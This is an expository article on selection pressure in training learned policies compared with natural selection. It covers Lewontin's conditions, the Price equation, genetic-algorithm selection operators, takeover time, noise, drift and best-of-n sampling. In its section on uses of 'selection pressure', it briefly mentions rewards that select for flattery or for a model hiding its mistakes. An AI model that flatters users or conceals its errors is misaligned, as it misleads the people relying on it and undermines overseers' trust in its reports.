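# Selection pressure in the training of learned policies, and how it differs from natural selection

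## What selection requires, and what fills each role in training

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A simulated robot's policy takes in joint angles and puts out motor commands; a language model's policy takes in the text so far and puts out a probability for each possible next piece of text. A learned policy comes from a training process that scores behaviour and changes the rule in response, rather than from programmers writing the rule line by line. Researchers often describe this process in terms of natural selection. Some also copy the mechanism of natural selection, running populations of policies in which high scorers leave mutated copies and low scorers are removed. Others train a single policy, with no rivals or offspring, and still call the process selection. Whether these are all the same process depends on what selection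 requires.

Most learned policies are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. Training changes the numbers inside the chain, which are called parameters or weights. In reinforcement learning, the changes depend on a reward, a number that a game, simulator or grader returns after the agent acts, such as the distance a robot covered. In other kinds of training, they depend on an error, the gap between the network's output and the output its designers wanted.

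Gradient descent, the usual method, computes how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error. For example, if a toy network has one parameter, set to 1, and its error is the squared distance between that parameter and 3, the slope of the error is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves up by 0.4 to 1.4, where the slope is −3.2 and the next step is 0.32. In a large network, each step adjusts billions of parameters at once. Training on rewards needs an extra stage, because a game provides no formula whose slope could be computed. The trainer lets the policy act many times and estimates which changes would make the well-rewarded actions more probable. Whether it uses errors or rewards, training adjusts a single network from start to finish.

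### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). He wrote that a population will evolve while all three hold.

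The argument uses organisms only as an example. Lewontin pointed out that the conditions do not depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would satisfy them as well as genes would. He also pointed out that they do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. He also described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues supplied strands of RNA with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying mistakes produced mutant strands, and those that were copied faster took over. One mutant was fitter than the original strand only when the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying: with the chemical, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, while without it both doubled every minute.

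Lewontin later changed the third condition to require heritable traits instead of heritable fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows why with an example. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, then the next generation is taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success in that generation.

Four terms need fixing before the conditions can do any work on training.

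In biology, fitness is the expected number of descendants. In evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that imitates evolution, fitness is the score used to decide which candidates get copied. The score determines the number of copies through a rule the programmer chooses. Under one rule, two policies that score 90 and 89 may leave one copy each; under another, the first may leave two and the second none.

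A lineage is a chain of parents and offspring followed through time. Heritability is the share of the measured differences between parents that reappears among their offspring. Godfrey-Smith defines it as the slope of the straight line that best predicts offspring trait from parent trait, which has the advantage of assuming nothing about genes. The slope is 1 if offspring are exact copies of their parents, and 0 if they are no more like their own parents than like anyone else's.

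Drift is change due to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws a large handful gets roughly the urn's proportions of colours, but a small handful may differ from them. Removing the blindfold and picking out red balls is the analogue of selection. On this account, a process is drift if heritable differences between individuals have no causal effect on which of them reproduce, whatever the outcome.

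The conditions have borderline cases, some of which matter for machine learning. One is culling, in which some members of a population die and others live, depending on their type, and none reproduce. A laboratory that trains ten networks from different random starting points and keeps the best is culling. Lewontin's later conditions exclude this case because they are stated in terms of offspring, but his 1970 wording, which mentions survival, seems to include it. Godfrey-Smith regards culling as part of natural selection but not sufficient for it, though he doubts there is a fact about how little of the process still counts as natural selection.

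Counting offspring can also hide differences in fitness when types reproduce at different speeds. Suppose type A splits in two every day and type B every second day. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by about 1.41, so A takes over. When policies don't reproduce on a common schedule, fitness therefore has to be measured as a growth rate.

The list does not require variation to be random, though many people would expect it to. Godfrey-Smith leaves this condition out on purpose, because evolution by natural selection can work on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, although selection then explains less of the result. So a training method can still meet the requirements when its variants come from a process more directed than random mutation.

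### The Price equation

The three conditions are verbal, and they do not say how much change to expect. In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that accounts for all of it. Take a set of parents and a set of offspring, and assign each offspring to its parent. Let *z* be a parent's value for some trait. Let *w* be its relative fitness, the number of its offspring divided by the average number. Let Δ*z* be the difference between the parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Then

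change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

where Cov is the covariance across parents and E is the average across parents. The covariance is the selection term: it is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other is the transmission term, which collects every systematic difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

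*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) gives the full derivation, which is simple accounting. A parent that makes up a share *q* of its generation has descendants that make up a share *qw* of the next. The offspring mean is therefore the sum of *qw*(*z* + Δ*z*), and the parental mean is the sum of *qz*. Subtracting the parental mean from the offspring mean gives two terms. The first, E(*wz*) − E(*z*), is the covariance of *w* and *z*, because relative fitness *w* averages 1 by definition. The second is E(*w* Δ*z*).

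In this example, four policies steer a robot through a maze, and the trait is the probability that a policy enters an unfamiliar corridor. A training program scores the policies and copies them exactly.

| Policy | Trait *z* | Copies *w* | *w* × *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The covariance is the mean of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two means, or 0.65 − 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.15. Statistical software that divides by three instead of four will return 0.20, which is wrong for this purpose. The new population has traits 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.65. Copying was exact, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise.

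The covariance also equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness on the trait, here 0.05 × 3. Gardner regards this as a mathematical form of Darwin's argument, since selection on a trait needs both variation and a connection with fitness. Selection also reduces the variation it needs. After one round the variance has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0275, and with exact copying no policy with a trait value above 0.8 can ever appear.

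If every copy instead comes out 0.05 below its parent, the selection term stays at 0.15, but the transmission term is −0.05 and the mean rises only to 0.60. Heritability is still exactly 1, because the offspring differ from one another by as much as their parents did. A loss of 0.15 per copy would cancel selection entirely. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case of this kind, due to the philosopher Robert Brandon, with twelve individuals, clear fitness differences, a heritability of 0.74 and no change from one generation to the next.

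If copying instead blends each policy halfway with the population's average, heritability drops to 0.5. The transmission term becomes −0.075, and the mean rises by 0.075, which is half of 0.15. Animal breeders rely on this pattern when they multiply the strength of selection by heritability to predict the response. If errors raise values as often as they lower them, so that D's two copies come out at 0.75 and 0.85, the transmission term is zero again. The mean is 0.65, as before, but the population now contains a value that it did not have.

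The breeder's equation can fail even without a general bias in transmission. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, three short individuals (trait 1) and two tall ones (trait 2) leave one offspring each, all with their parent's trait value. A third tall individual leaves seven offspring, whose average is only 1.571. Tall parents have more offspring and taller offspring on average, and the slope of offspring on parent is 0.86. Yet the population mean stays at 1.5, because the tall parent with the most offspring doesn't reliably pass on its height. The Price equation accounts for this with a selection term of +0.25 and a transmission term of −0.25. The same problem can arise in any training method in which the best policy is also the most fragile under mutation.

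The selection term can be zero even when policies differ in fitness. Suppose the four maze policies leave 0, 2, 2 and 0 copies, so that those with middle trait values do best. The covariance between fitness and the trait is then zero and the mean does not move, although half the policies have vanished. The spread of the trait has changed, which a different measurement can show. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that *z* may be any property of the individuals, including the squared distance from the mean. With that measurement, the selection term is −0.04, because the variance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01.

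Chance is harder to separate out. If the program ignores the scores and draws four parents at random, with replacement, the mean will still rise by 0.15 or more in about 14 per cent of generations (35 of the 256 equally likely draws). In those generations the covariance between trait and realised copies will also be 0.15 or more, even though no selection has taken place. Gardner's remedy is to replace realised copies with expected copies, which in a random draw are 1 for every policy, so the selection term is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* warns that the equation does not determine which random influences belong in the expectation, a problem that applies directly to noisy evaluations. If a policy scores well because it drew an easy maze, its extra copies count as selection or drift depending on whether the analyst treats the maze as part of fitness or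 as luck.

Critics have called the equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank and Gardner both accept that the equation is an identity but deny that this makes it useless, because it defines selection and was never a forecast. Predicting the maze policies' third generation would require facts that the equation does not contain, such as how the new policies will score.

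This defence creates a problem for anyone who hopes to settle what training is by writing it in the form of Price's equation. Frank stresses that the equation holds for any two sets with a mapping between them, and that descendants can be assigned to ancestors arbitrarily, so nearly any training run will fit, given some choice of parents and offspring. The fit is no evidence of selection in Lewontin's sense unless there is independent reason to think that the "offspring" came from their "parents" by something like copying. Gardner's own restriction helps a little. He says a covariance is a selection term only if *w* is a growth factor that turns one set of proportions into another.

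### Three uses of "selection pressure"

In biology, selection pressure is how strongly differences in fitness change which variants or traits are present afterwards. In writing on machine learning, the phrase refers to three different things.

In work on evolutionary algorithms, the term "selection pressure" keeps roughly its biological meaning. Variants in a population leave unequal numbers of copies, and the designer can increase or reduce this inequality and measure the effect.

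Writers on reinforcement learning, though, also say that a reward "selects for" flattery, or puts "selection pressure" on a model to hide its mistakes. They usually have in mind a single policy that acts and receives a reward. The gradient then changes the policy's parameters to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely, and the "pressure" is the size and direction of that update. Some theorists think the phrase is literally accurate. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, holds that the Darwinian framework applies wherever there is inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, "or expansion, or persistence", and reads the selection term of the Price equation as variance multiplied by a gradient. That list is broader than Lewontin's later one, since persistence alone would count culling as selection, and Grimmer's mathematical case needs separate examination.

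People also use the phrase "selection pressure" when discussing the AI industry. A company trains several versions of a model and releases one, customers move to the product they prefer, and the developers build the next model on the parts that sold. Here people choose among finished models, and a model has descendants only to the extent that its weights, data or design go into a successor.

These uses are easy to confuse because all three kinds of selection can act on one system. A company may train a model with gradient updates, keep the best of several runs, and then lose customers to a rival. But a finding about one kind does not automatically apply to the others. For example, a stronger preference for high scorers reduces variety in a population, but that does not by itself show anything about a single network, which has no population to lose variety from.

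The Stanford entry on natural selection distinguishes two senses of "selection" in biology. The focused sense covers only the differences in reproduction that the covariance term measures. The capacious sense covers the full cycle of variation, reproduction and inheritance, and this is the sense that Lewontin's conditions describe. Training may involve selection in the focused sense but not the capacious one, as with the laboratory that keeps one network out of ten.

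### Who plays which part

According to Gardner, any selection term requires a unit of selection, an arena that contains the units, a character that varies among them, and a target, which is the quantity that serves as fitness. Four training methods differ in what fills these roles.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of policies, scores them, and makes the next population from mutated copies of the high scorers, sometimes mixing the parameters of two parents. A modern evolution strategy keeps one parent. It makes many variants by adding random noise to the parent's parameters, scores each variant, and shifts the parent's parameters by the score-weighted average of the noise. Population-based training runs gradient descent on several networks in parallel. It periodically overwrites a low scorer with a high scorer's parameters and training settings, such as the step size, and then varies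 the settings. The toy example above uses single-policy gradient training.

| | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy | Population-based training | Single-policy gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | One policy in the population | One noisy variant of the parent | One of the networks in training | The policy itself, with no others beside it |
| **Genotype** | The parameters, or a code from which the program builds them | The parent's parameters plus the variant's noise | The parameters together with the training settings | The parameters, if anything |
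| **Generation** | One round of scoring and copying | One round of noise, scoring and averaging | No common one; the interval between comparisons comes closest | One update, by courtesy |
| **Death** | The program drops a policy from the population | Every variant goes after scoring, good or bad | A better network's copy overwrites a worse network | None; new parameter values replace old ones |

The genetic algorithm meets the requirements for selection most easily. The fact that a program reproduces the policies is only a weak objection, because genes don't copy themselves unaided either. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term replicator for anything of which copies are made, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) observes that genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery. Godfrey-Smith's account of heredity requires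 even less, since offspring need not be faithful copies and need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation.

An evolution strategy discards all the variants, including the best one, and the next parent is a blend that may match none of them. This makes it unclear whose offspring the new parent is. Frank's version of the equation allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each with a fractional share, so the new parent could count as the offspring of several variants. The equation doesn't require that reading, however. One could equally say that the parent is the only individual with a lineage, and that the variants are samples used to estimate the slope.

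Population-based training explicitly copies networks, but most of the change happens between copyings, while each network learns by gradient descent. A network also passes on everything it has learned since it was itself created as a copy, so the transmission term is large and, if training goes well, positive. Survivors continue alongside their copies, and they can be counted using the convention in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, a study of simulated populations, where an individual that survives the interval counts as one of its own offspring. Under this convention, a network that persists and gives its parameters to one other has a fitness of 2, and the network it overwrote has a fitness of 0.

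The last column is the hardest to describe as selection. In the Price equation, a single policy has a relative fitness of 1, because its fitness is the population average, so the covariance term is zero. Any improvement, however large, therefore falls entirely in the transmission term, which Gardner describes as everything that is not selection.

That result depends on treating the policy as the unit. Suppose a language model produces eight answers to the same question, and training then makes the better answers more probable. If the answers are the units, each has one share of the probability before the update and a different share after it, and the ratio of the two is the kind of growth factor Gardner asks for. The selection term is then no longer zero. It remains unclear whether an answer that has become more probable has left descendants, or whether this method only labels two states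 of a single changed network as parent and child.

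## How selection pressure is set and measured

A genetic algorithm's selection operator is the rule that determines, from the policies' scores, which ones are copied and how often. The choice of operator strongly affects how many policies are copied. With identical policies and scores, about 43 per cent of a large population leaves no copies under one common setting and about 73 per cent under another.

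### The operators

Fitness-proportional selection gives each policy a chance of becoming a parent equal to its share of the total score. It is usually pictured as a roulette wheel with slots sized in proportion to the scores, spun once for every place in the next generation. Linear ranking sorts the policies and raises their chances in equal steps from worst to best, so the scores affect only the order. Truncation selection discards every policy below a cut-off, such as the median, and gives the rest equal chances. Tournament selection draws a few policies at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats this until the next generation is full.

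Suppose four policies make a simulated robot walk 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. The table shows how many copies of each to expect in the next generation, which also has four policies. It also shows how these numbers change if the programmer adds 100 points to every score (say, as a bonus for finishing the trial), and later in training, when the four policies have converged on scores of 37 to 40. Each tournament is between two different policies.

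| Operator | Scores | Expected copies, worst to best | Rise in mean score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.40, 0.80, 1.20, 1.60 | 0.45 |
| Proportional | 110, 120, 130, 140 | 0.88, 0.96, 1.04, 1.12 | 0.09 |
| Proportional | 37, 38, 39, 40 | 0.96, 0.99, 1.01, 1.04 | 0.03 |
| Linear ranking, or tournaments of two | Any of the three sets | 0, 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 0.75 |
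| Truncation to the best half | Any of the three sets | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.89 |

The bonus, a constant added to every score, doesn't change which policy walks further, but it removes four fifths of the pressure under proportional selection. Convergence removes even more. A policy's expected number of copies is its score divided by the mean score, so selection raises the mean score by the variance of the scores divided by their mean. Measured in standard deviations, this rise equals the standard deviation divided by the mean. The bonus reduces that ratio by raising the mean without changing the standard deviation, while convergence reduces it by shrinking the standard deviation.

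Proportional selection therefore depends on where the zero of the scale lies, which is arbitrary for most rewards. Subtracting 10 from the original scores would give each policy the same number of copies as ranking does, and subtracting 20 would give one policy a negative chance of reproducing. Whitacre (2007), in *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*, concludes that the method is difficult to use in practice because it needs a scaling function fitted to each problem.

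Ranking also has a drawback, because it ignores how far apart the scores are. If the best policy walked 4,000 metres instead of 40, ranking would still give it two copies, while proportional selection would give it 3.94 of the four places. Ranking therefore slows the spread of a real improvement, such as learning to run, but it also limits the spread of a policy that scores well by exploiting a bug in the simulator.

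The table gives ranking and pairwise tournaments a single row because they agree exactly here. Four policies form six pairs, of which the best policy wins three, the second-best two, the third-best one, and the worst none. Goldberg and Deb showed in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991) that the two operators have the same expected results in general. They also covered a weaker tournament in which the better of two contestants wins only with a fixed probability between one half and 1, which lets a designer reduce the pressure continuously. They found tournaments the easiest of the operators they compared to run in parallel, because no step has to sum or sort over the whole population.

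All of these figures are expectations. In a population of 1,000 with pairwise tournaments, the program makes 2,000 random draws per generation, and the probability that the best policy appears in none of them is 0.999 to the power 2,000, or about 14 per cent. Elitism removes this risk by always carrying the best policy found so far into the next generation unchanged, however the operator fills the other places.

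### Intensity, takeover time and loss of diversity

The last column of the table gives the selection intensity, which is the rise in mean fitness caused by one round of selection, measured in standard deviations of fitness. This measure can be compared across operators and scoring scales. The standard figures assume a large population with normally distributed scores, so they differ from those for four policies with evenly spaced scores.

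In a pairwise tournament, the winner beats the average of the two contestants by half the gap between them. The gap between two random draws from a normal distribution averages 2/√π standard deviations, so the winner averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean. For larger tournaments, the selection intensity is the expected maximum of a larger sample. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, modeled tournament pressure with order statistics, the branch of probability that deals with such maxima. The intensity is about 0.85 for size 3, 1.16 for size 5 and 1.54 for size 10, but reaching 2.5 takes a tournament of about 100.

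Intensity covers a single round. Takeover time, which Goldberg and Deb introduced, is the number of generations the best variant needs to fill the population when selection alone acts. For tournaments they calculated it by following everything except the best variant. Let *Q* be the share of the population that is not the best. A tournament of size *s* produces a winner from this share only if all *s* contestants come from it, which happens with probability *Q* to the power *s*. After *t* generations the share is the original *Q* raised to the power *s*ᵗ. Starting from one copy of the best among *n* and stopping when only one other individual is left gives, approximately,

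*t* = [ln *n* + ln(ln *n*)] / ln *s*

In tournament selection, the best variant takes over a population of n individuals in about (ln n + ln(ln n)) / ln s generations, where s is the tournament size. For 1,000 individuals, the numerator is 6.91 + 1.93 = 8.84, so takeover takes about 13 generations at size 2 and about 4 at size 10. At size 2, the best variant roughly doubles its numbers each generation at first. It reaches 40 per cent of the population after nine generations and 64 per cent after ten, then slows because most of its opponents are copies of itself.

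Proportional selection is far slower by this measure. For *n* = 1,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb estimate *n* ln *n* − 1 generations, or about 6,900, because the best variant scores hardly more than the second best. Raising every score to the third power before selection only divides that number by three.

Selection pressure can also come from the choice of which individuals to delete. Genitor, a genetic algorithm by Darrell Whitley, adds one offspring at a time and always deletes the worst individual. Goldberg and Deb calculated that even if Genitor picked parents at random, the best variant would multiply by about 2.7 per generation's worth of births, more than under pairwise tournaments. If parent selection also strongly favors higher-ranked individuals, the factor is about 7.4. They argued that this growth rate was enough to explain the results Whitley had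 credited to Genitor's one-at-a-time design, though they did not run the matched comparison that would settle it. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* recommend deleting the worst individual only with large populations or a ban on duplicates.

A third measure is loss of diversity, which Blickle and Thiele defined as the proportion of individuals that selection leaves without a copy. They estimated it at 25 per cent for pairwise tournaments. Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, found 43 per cent for large populations, both by simulation and by an exact calculation. The earlier estimate was lower because it used the expected make-up of the next generation, and so did not count good individuals that went unselected by chance.

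Truncation loses more individuals than tournament selection of similar intensity. Keeping the best half gives an intensity of about 0.80, slightly below that of three-way tournaments. But by Motoki's formulas it loses 57 per cent of the individuals, against 50 per cent for the tournaments, in which even a mediocre policy has some chance of being selected. The measure counts individuals rather than distinct policies, so it includes the loss of one of two identical policies, which does not harm the search.

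None of these measures tells a designer how long a genetic algorithm will take to solve a problem, because selection alone creates nothing new. For that, theorists use simple test problems. In the counting problem, a candidate is a string of *ℓ* zeros and ones, and its score is the number of ones. Sastry and Goldberg (2004), in *Let's Get Ready to Rumble*, use a formula of Miller and Goldberg's for the number of generations until the population converges:

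*t* = (π / 2*I*) √*ℓ*

where *I* is the selection intensity. The square root has a simple source. If a share *p* of all the bits are ones, and mixing between parents keeps the bits independent, then scores have a standard deviation of √(*ℓp*(1 − *p*)). Each round raises the mean by *I* times that amount. For 100 bits, half of them ones, the standard deviation is 5, so pairwise tournaments raise the mean from 50 to about 52.8 in the first generation. Gains shrink as *p* approaches 1 and the strings become alike. Adding up the generations from *p* = ½ to *p* = 1 gives the formula, and for 100 bits it comes to about 28 generations at size 2 and 10 at size 10.

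| Tournament size | Selection intensity | Takeover, 1,000 individuals | Loss of diversity, large population | Convergence, 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 13 generations | 43% | 28 generations |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 | 50% | 19 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5 | 61% | 14 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4 | 73% | 10 |

Stronger selection seems to have no downside on the counting problem, because each additional 1 improves the string and the search can't get stuck at a local optimum. Few tasks for learned policies have these properties.

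### Noisy scores

A policy's score is usually a sample, and a tournament between two walking policies may go to the one that drew the easier ground. Animal and plant breeders met this problem long before computer scientists did, because a cow's milk yield reflects her feed as well as her genes. Iowa State University's *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter, gives the breeder's equation in the form

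*R* = *i* *h*² *σ*ₚ

where *R* is the rise in the next generation's mean, *i* the selection intensity, *h*² the heritability and *σ*ₚ the standard deviation of what the breeder measures.

To apply the breeder's equation to policies, suppose that each measured score is a true score plus random noise and that copying is exact. Heritability is then the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true scores. If the noise and the true scores have equal variance, heritability is one half, and the standard deviation of measured scores is 1.41 times that of true scores. A round of pairwise tournaments picks parents whose measured scores average 0.56 × 1.41, or about 0.80, above the mean, in standard deviations of the true score. Half of that lead comes from noise, so the offspring improve by about 0.40 of these standard deviations, compared with 0.56 if the scores had no noise.

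Elitism can keep a policy in the population for generations because of one exceptionally easy trial, unless the program scores it again.

Averaging several trials is the obvious remedy, but using four trials per policy raises the gain from 0.40 to about 0.50 and requires four times as much evaluation. Switching from tournaments of two to tournaments of three, with one trial per policy, raises the gain to 0.60 without extra trials. The larger tournaments also reduce diversity more, which shows up only in later generations.

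Noise slows convergence too. In Sastry and Goldberg's model, noise equal to the spread of true scores multiplies both the number of generations and the necessary population size by about 1.41, so the search needs twice as many evaluations. They compared this with a method that keeps a single candidate and tries every possible change to one part of it at a time. The single-candidate method was faster without noise but slower with it, because it had to repeat each trial many times to get a reliable result. A population tests the same part in many individuals at once, which averages out the errors automatically.

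### Drift and premature convergence

Scores play no part in a tournament of size 1, so the result is pure drift. Motoki calculated that in populations of ten or more, about 35 per cent of individuals then leave no copy. This share approaches 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, as the population grows.

The share lost per generation hardly depends on population size, but variety falls faster in small populations. Any two members of the new generation are copies of the same parent with probability 1/*n*. In a population of 20, the chance that two randomly chosen policies differ therefore falls by 5 per cent per generation and halves in about 14 generations. In a population of 1,000, it takes nearly 700 generations to halve. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs any advantage smaller than about 1/*n* in expected copies, so selection cannot reliably preserve an improvement that yields 3 per cent more offspring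 in a population of 20.

Programmers can reduce this kind of chance without changing the selection pressure. The program can spin the roulette wheel once and select policies at equally spaced markers around the rim, instead of spinning it once per place, so that a policy whose expected number of copies is one gets exactly one.

Chance also affects which parts of a policy survive selection. A small improvement in how a robot places its feet may be lost because the policy containing it steers badly. Goldberg, Deb and Clark, in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, call the variation that other parts contribute collateral noise, and they derive the population size needed to choose correctly despite it. According to Goldberg and Deb, the parts with the largest effects usually settle first. Once those parts are the same in every policy, they stop adding noise, and selection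 can begin to act on smaller differences if the better versions still exist. By then, a bad version of a minor part may have spread through the whole population only because it came with a good version of a major one.

A later formula in Sastry and Goldberg predicts that a population of about 41 is enough to get all but about one bit right on the 100-bit counting problem. With noise equal to the spread of true scores, the population needed rises to about 58. Harder problems, in which several parts must be right together before the score improves, need much larger populations.

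Premature convergence occurs when one variant fills a population before the search has found anything better. Mixing the parameters of two identical parents produces nothing new, so only mutation can then introduce new variants. Goldberg and Deb calculate that waiting for mutation to restore a lost combination is reasonable if one or two parts are missing, but that the wait grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be right at once. Takeover time indicates roughly how long a search can rely on the variety it started with.

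No single selection intensity is right for every task. Goldberg and Deb list several compromises, including starting with weak selection and gradually strengthening it, or selecting hard from the start and relying on mutation to repair the damage. They thought the second would work only on easy problems. They also suggest adjusting fitness to keep separate groups alive, which belongs with the study of competition between variants.

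### Selection among neighbours

A designer can also slow takeover by restricting which individuals compete with each other. In a cellular genetic algorithm, each individual occupies one square of a grid whose opposite edges join, and selection compares it only with the individuals in adjacent squares. A good variant can therefore spread by at most one square per generation. On a 20 by 20 grid, the furthest square is 20 steps away, so takeover needs at least 20 generations. For an unrestricted population of the same 400 individuals, Goldberg and Deb estimate that takeover by pairwise tournaments needs about 11 generations. The difference grows with population size, because a good variant can double its numbers each generation in a mixed population, but on a grid it can spread only from the edge of the patch it already occupies.

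Simoncini, Collard and colleagues (2008), in *On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms*, weakened selection further in two ways. One method favoured competition along the columns of the grid over the rows. The other let the worse of two contestants win with a set probability. They tested both on a difficult problem, assigning facilities to locations so that heavy traffic travels short distances. With ordinary pairwise tournaments, one solution had filled the grid by generation 1,000, and improvement stopped. Reducing the pressure improved the results up to a point, after which they got worse.

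The best settings applied surprisingly weak selection pressure. When the worse contestant could win, results were best if it did so 80 to 85 per cent of the time. Some pressure remained because a separate elitist rule kept any solution that was better than its own offspring. At the best settings, takeover on an otherwise empty grid took between 66 and 80 generations.

The two methods worked best at different takeover times, which would not happen if takeover time were all that mattered. On the smallest of three test problems, the best settings corresponded to about 66 generations for the column method and 80 for the other, which gave slightly better solutions. On the two larger problems, the column method did better. Simoncini and colleagues concluded that measures of selection pressure alone do not explain performance. Both methods slow the spread of a good solution by similar amounts, but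 the column method produces columns that each settle on a different solution, while the other produces round patches that grow and meet.

The best setting also seems to depend on how long the search runs. In *From cells to islands* (Simoncini, Collard and colleagues, 2008), runs of the same column method on the same smallest problem lasted 1,500 generations and worked best at a strength of 0.86, where 0 means no preference for columns and 1 means that columns never interact. In the comparison of the two methods, which ran for 2,000 generations, the best strength was 0.92. A longer run leaves more time for slower selection, though the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

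### Best-of-*n* sampling as a tournament

Best-of-*n* sampling from a language model is a form of tournament selection. A program samples *n* answers to the same prompt, scores them with a grader (often another trained model), and returns only the highest scorer. This is one tournament of size *n*, drawn from the population of all answers the model might give, each represented in proportion to its probability. If the grader's scores are normally distributed, the intensities above apply unchanged, so the best of ten answers scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variance in the scores is noise, the gain in true quality falls to about 1.09 standard deviations of true quality, for the same reason as in the walking robots.

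Engineers commonly describe best-of-*n* by a different number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after selection. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made them. For best-of-*n* it is at most

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

An answer's rank *u*, between 0 and 1, is the share of possible answers it outscores. Before selection, all values of *u* are equally likely. The best of *n* answers ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank *u* by the derivative, *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners. Since ln *u* averages −1/*n* among them, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is an upper bound, because answers from a real model can tie or repeat, and the divergence may then be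 smaller.

| *n* | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Bound on divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The divergence measures how far selection has moved the model's answers, not whether they have improved. A grader that ranked answers alphabetically would produce the same divergence as an excellent one. Comparing the divergence with the gain shows how efficient the method is. For normally distributed scores, the smallest divergence that can raise the mean by a given amount is half the square of that amount. A gain of 1.54 needs a divergence of at least 1.18, so best-of-ten, at 1.40, moves the answers only a little further than necessary.

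Best-of-*n* sampling multiplies an answer's probability by at most *n*, so an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts will come out of best-of-100 at most once in ten thousand. Selection can make rare variants common, but it cannot add new ones, just as in a closed population with exact copying.

Best-of-*n* by itself involves no heredity. Choosing the best answer does not change the model's parameters, so new answers to the same prompt come from the same distribution as before. Best-of-*n* is a form of culling, like training ten networks and keeping one, except that it keeps a text instead of a network.

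Selection compounds over rounds if developers train the model on the winning answers. If the new model's ordinary answers have exactly the distribution that best-of-*n* gave the old one, applying best-of-*n* to the new model is equivalent to applying best-of-*n*² to the original. After *t* rounds, the result is equivalent to a single tournament of size *n*ᵗ, so three rounds with four answers each would match one choice among 64. The exponent *n*ᵗ also appears in Goldberg and Deb's takeover calculation, because each round of training plays the role of copying. Real training reproduces the winners only approximately, and the resulting differences belong in the transmission term of the Price equation.

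## Where new variants come from

Selection with exact copying adds no new variants, so new policies must come from changes to the copies. In organisms, these changes come from mutation and recombination. In training, they may come from adding random noise, combining two networks, taking a gradient step, or having a language model rewrite the parent's code. Some of these methods already use information about what the task rewards, so selection accounts for less of any improvement.

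### Blind and directed variation

When biologists call mutation random, they mean that the odds of a change don't depend on whether it would help the organism now. Some changes are still far more likely than others, because some copying errors in DNA are more common. A thought experiment can test for this kind of randomness by keeping a parent and the machinery that makes its variants fixed, and changing only what the present task rewards. The variation is blind if the odds among the possible changes stay the same, and directed if they shift towards changes that the new task rewards. A starving bacterium that mutates faster still varies blindly, provided that useful and useless changes become more frequent by the same factor.

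Gaussian noise adds an independent random number from a bell curve to each parameter. It is blind, meaning that the change doesn't depend on the target. In the earlier toy network, whose one parameter starts at 1 and has a target of 3, the noise is as likely to move the parameter to 0.6 as to 1.4, and the same would be true with a target of −1. A gradient step is directed toward the target, so it moved the parameter to 1.4 and would have moved it to 0.6 if the target had been −1.

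With one parameter, half of all small random changes reduce the error, so choosing changes without the gradient is only a small disadvantage. In a network with a million parameters, half still reduce the error, but by very little. A random direction among *n* parameters typically has about 1/√*n* of its length along the gradient, so a short random step changes the error by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. Choosing the best of 100 such steps raises this to about two and a half thousandths, because the best of 100 draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

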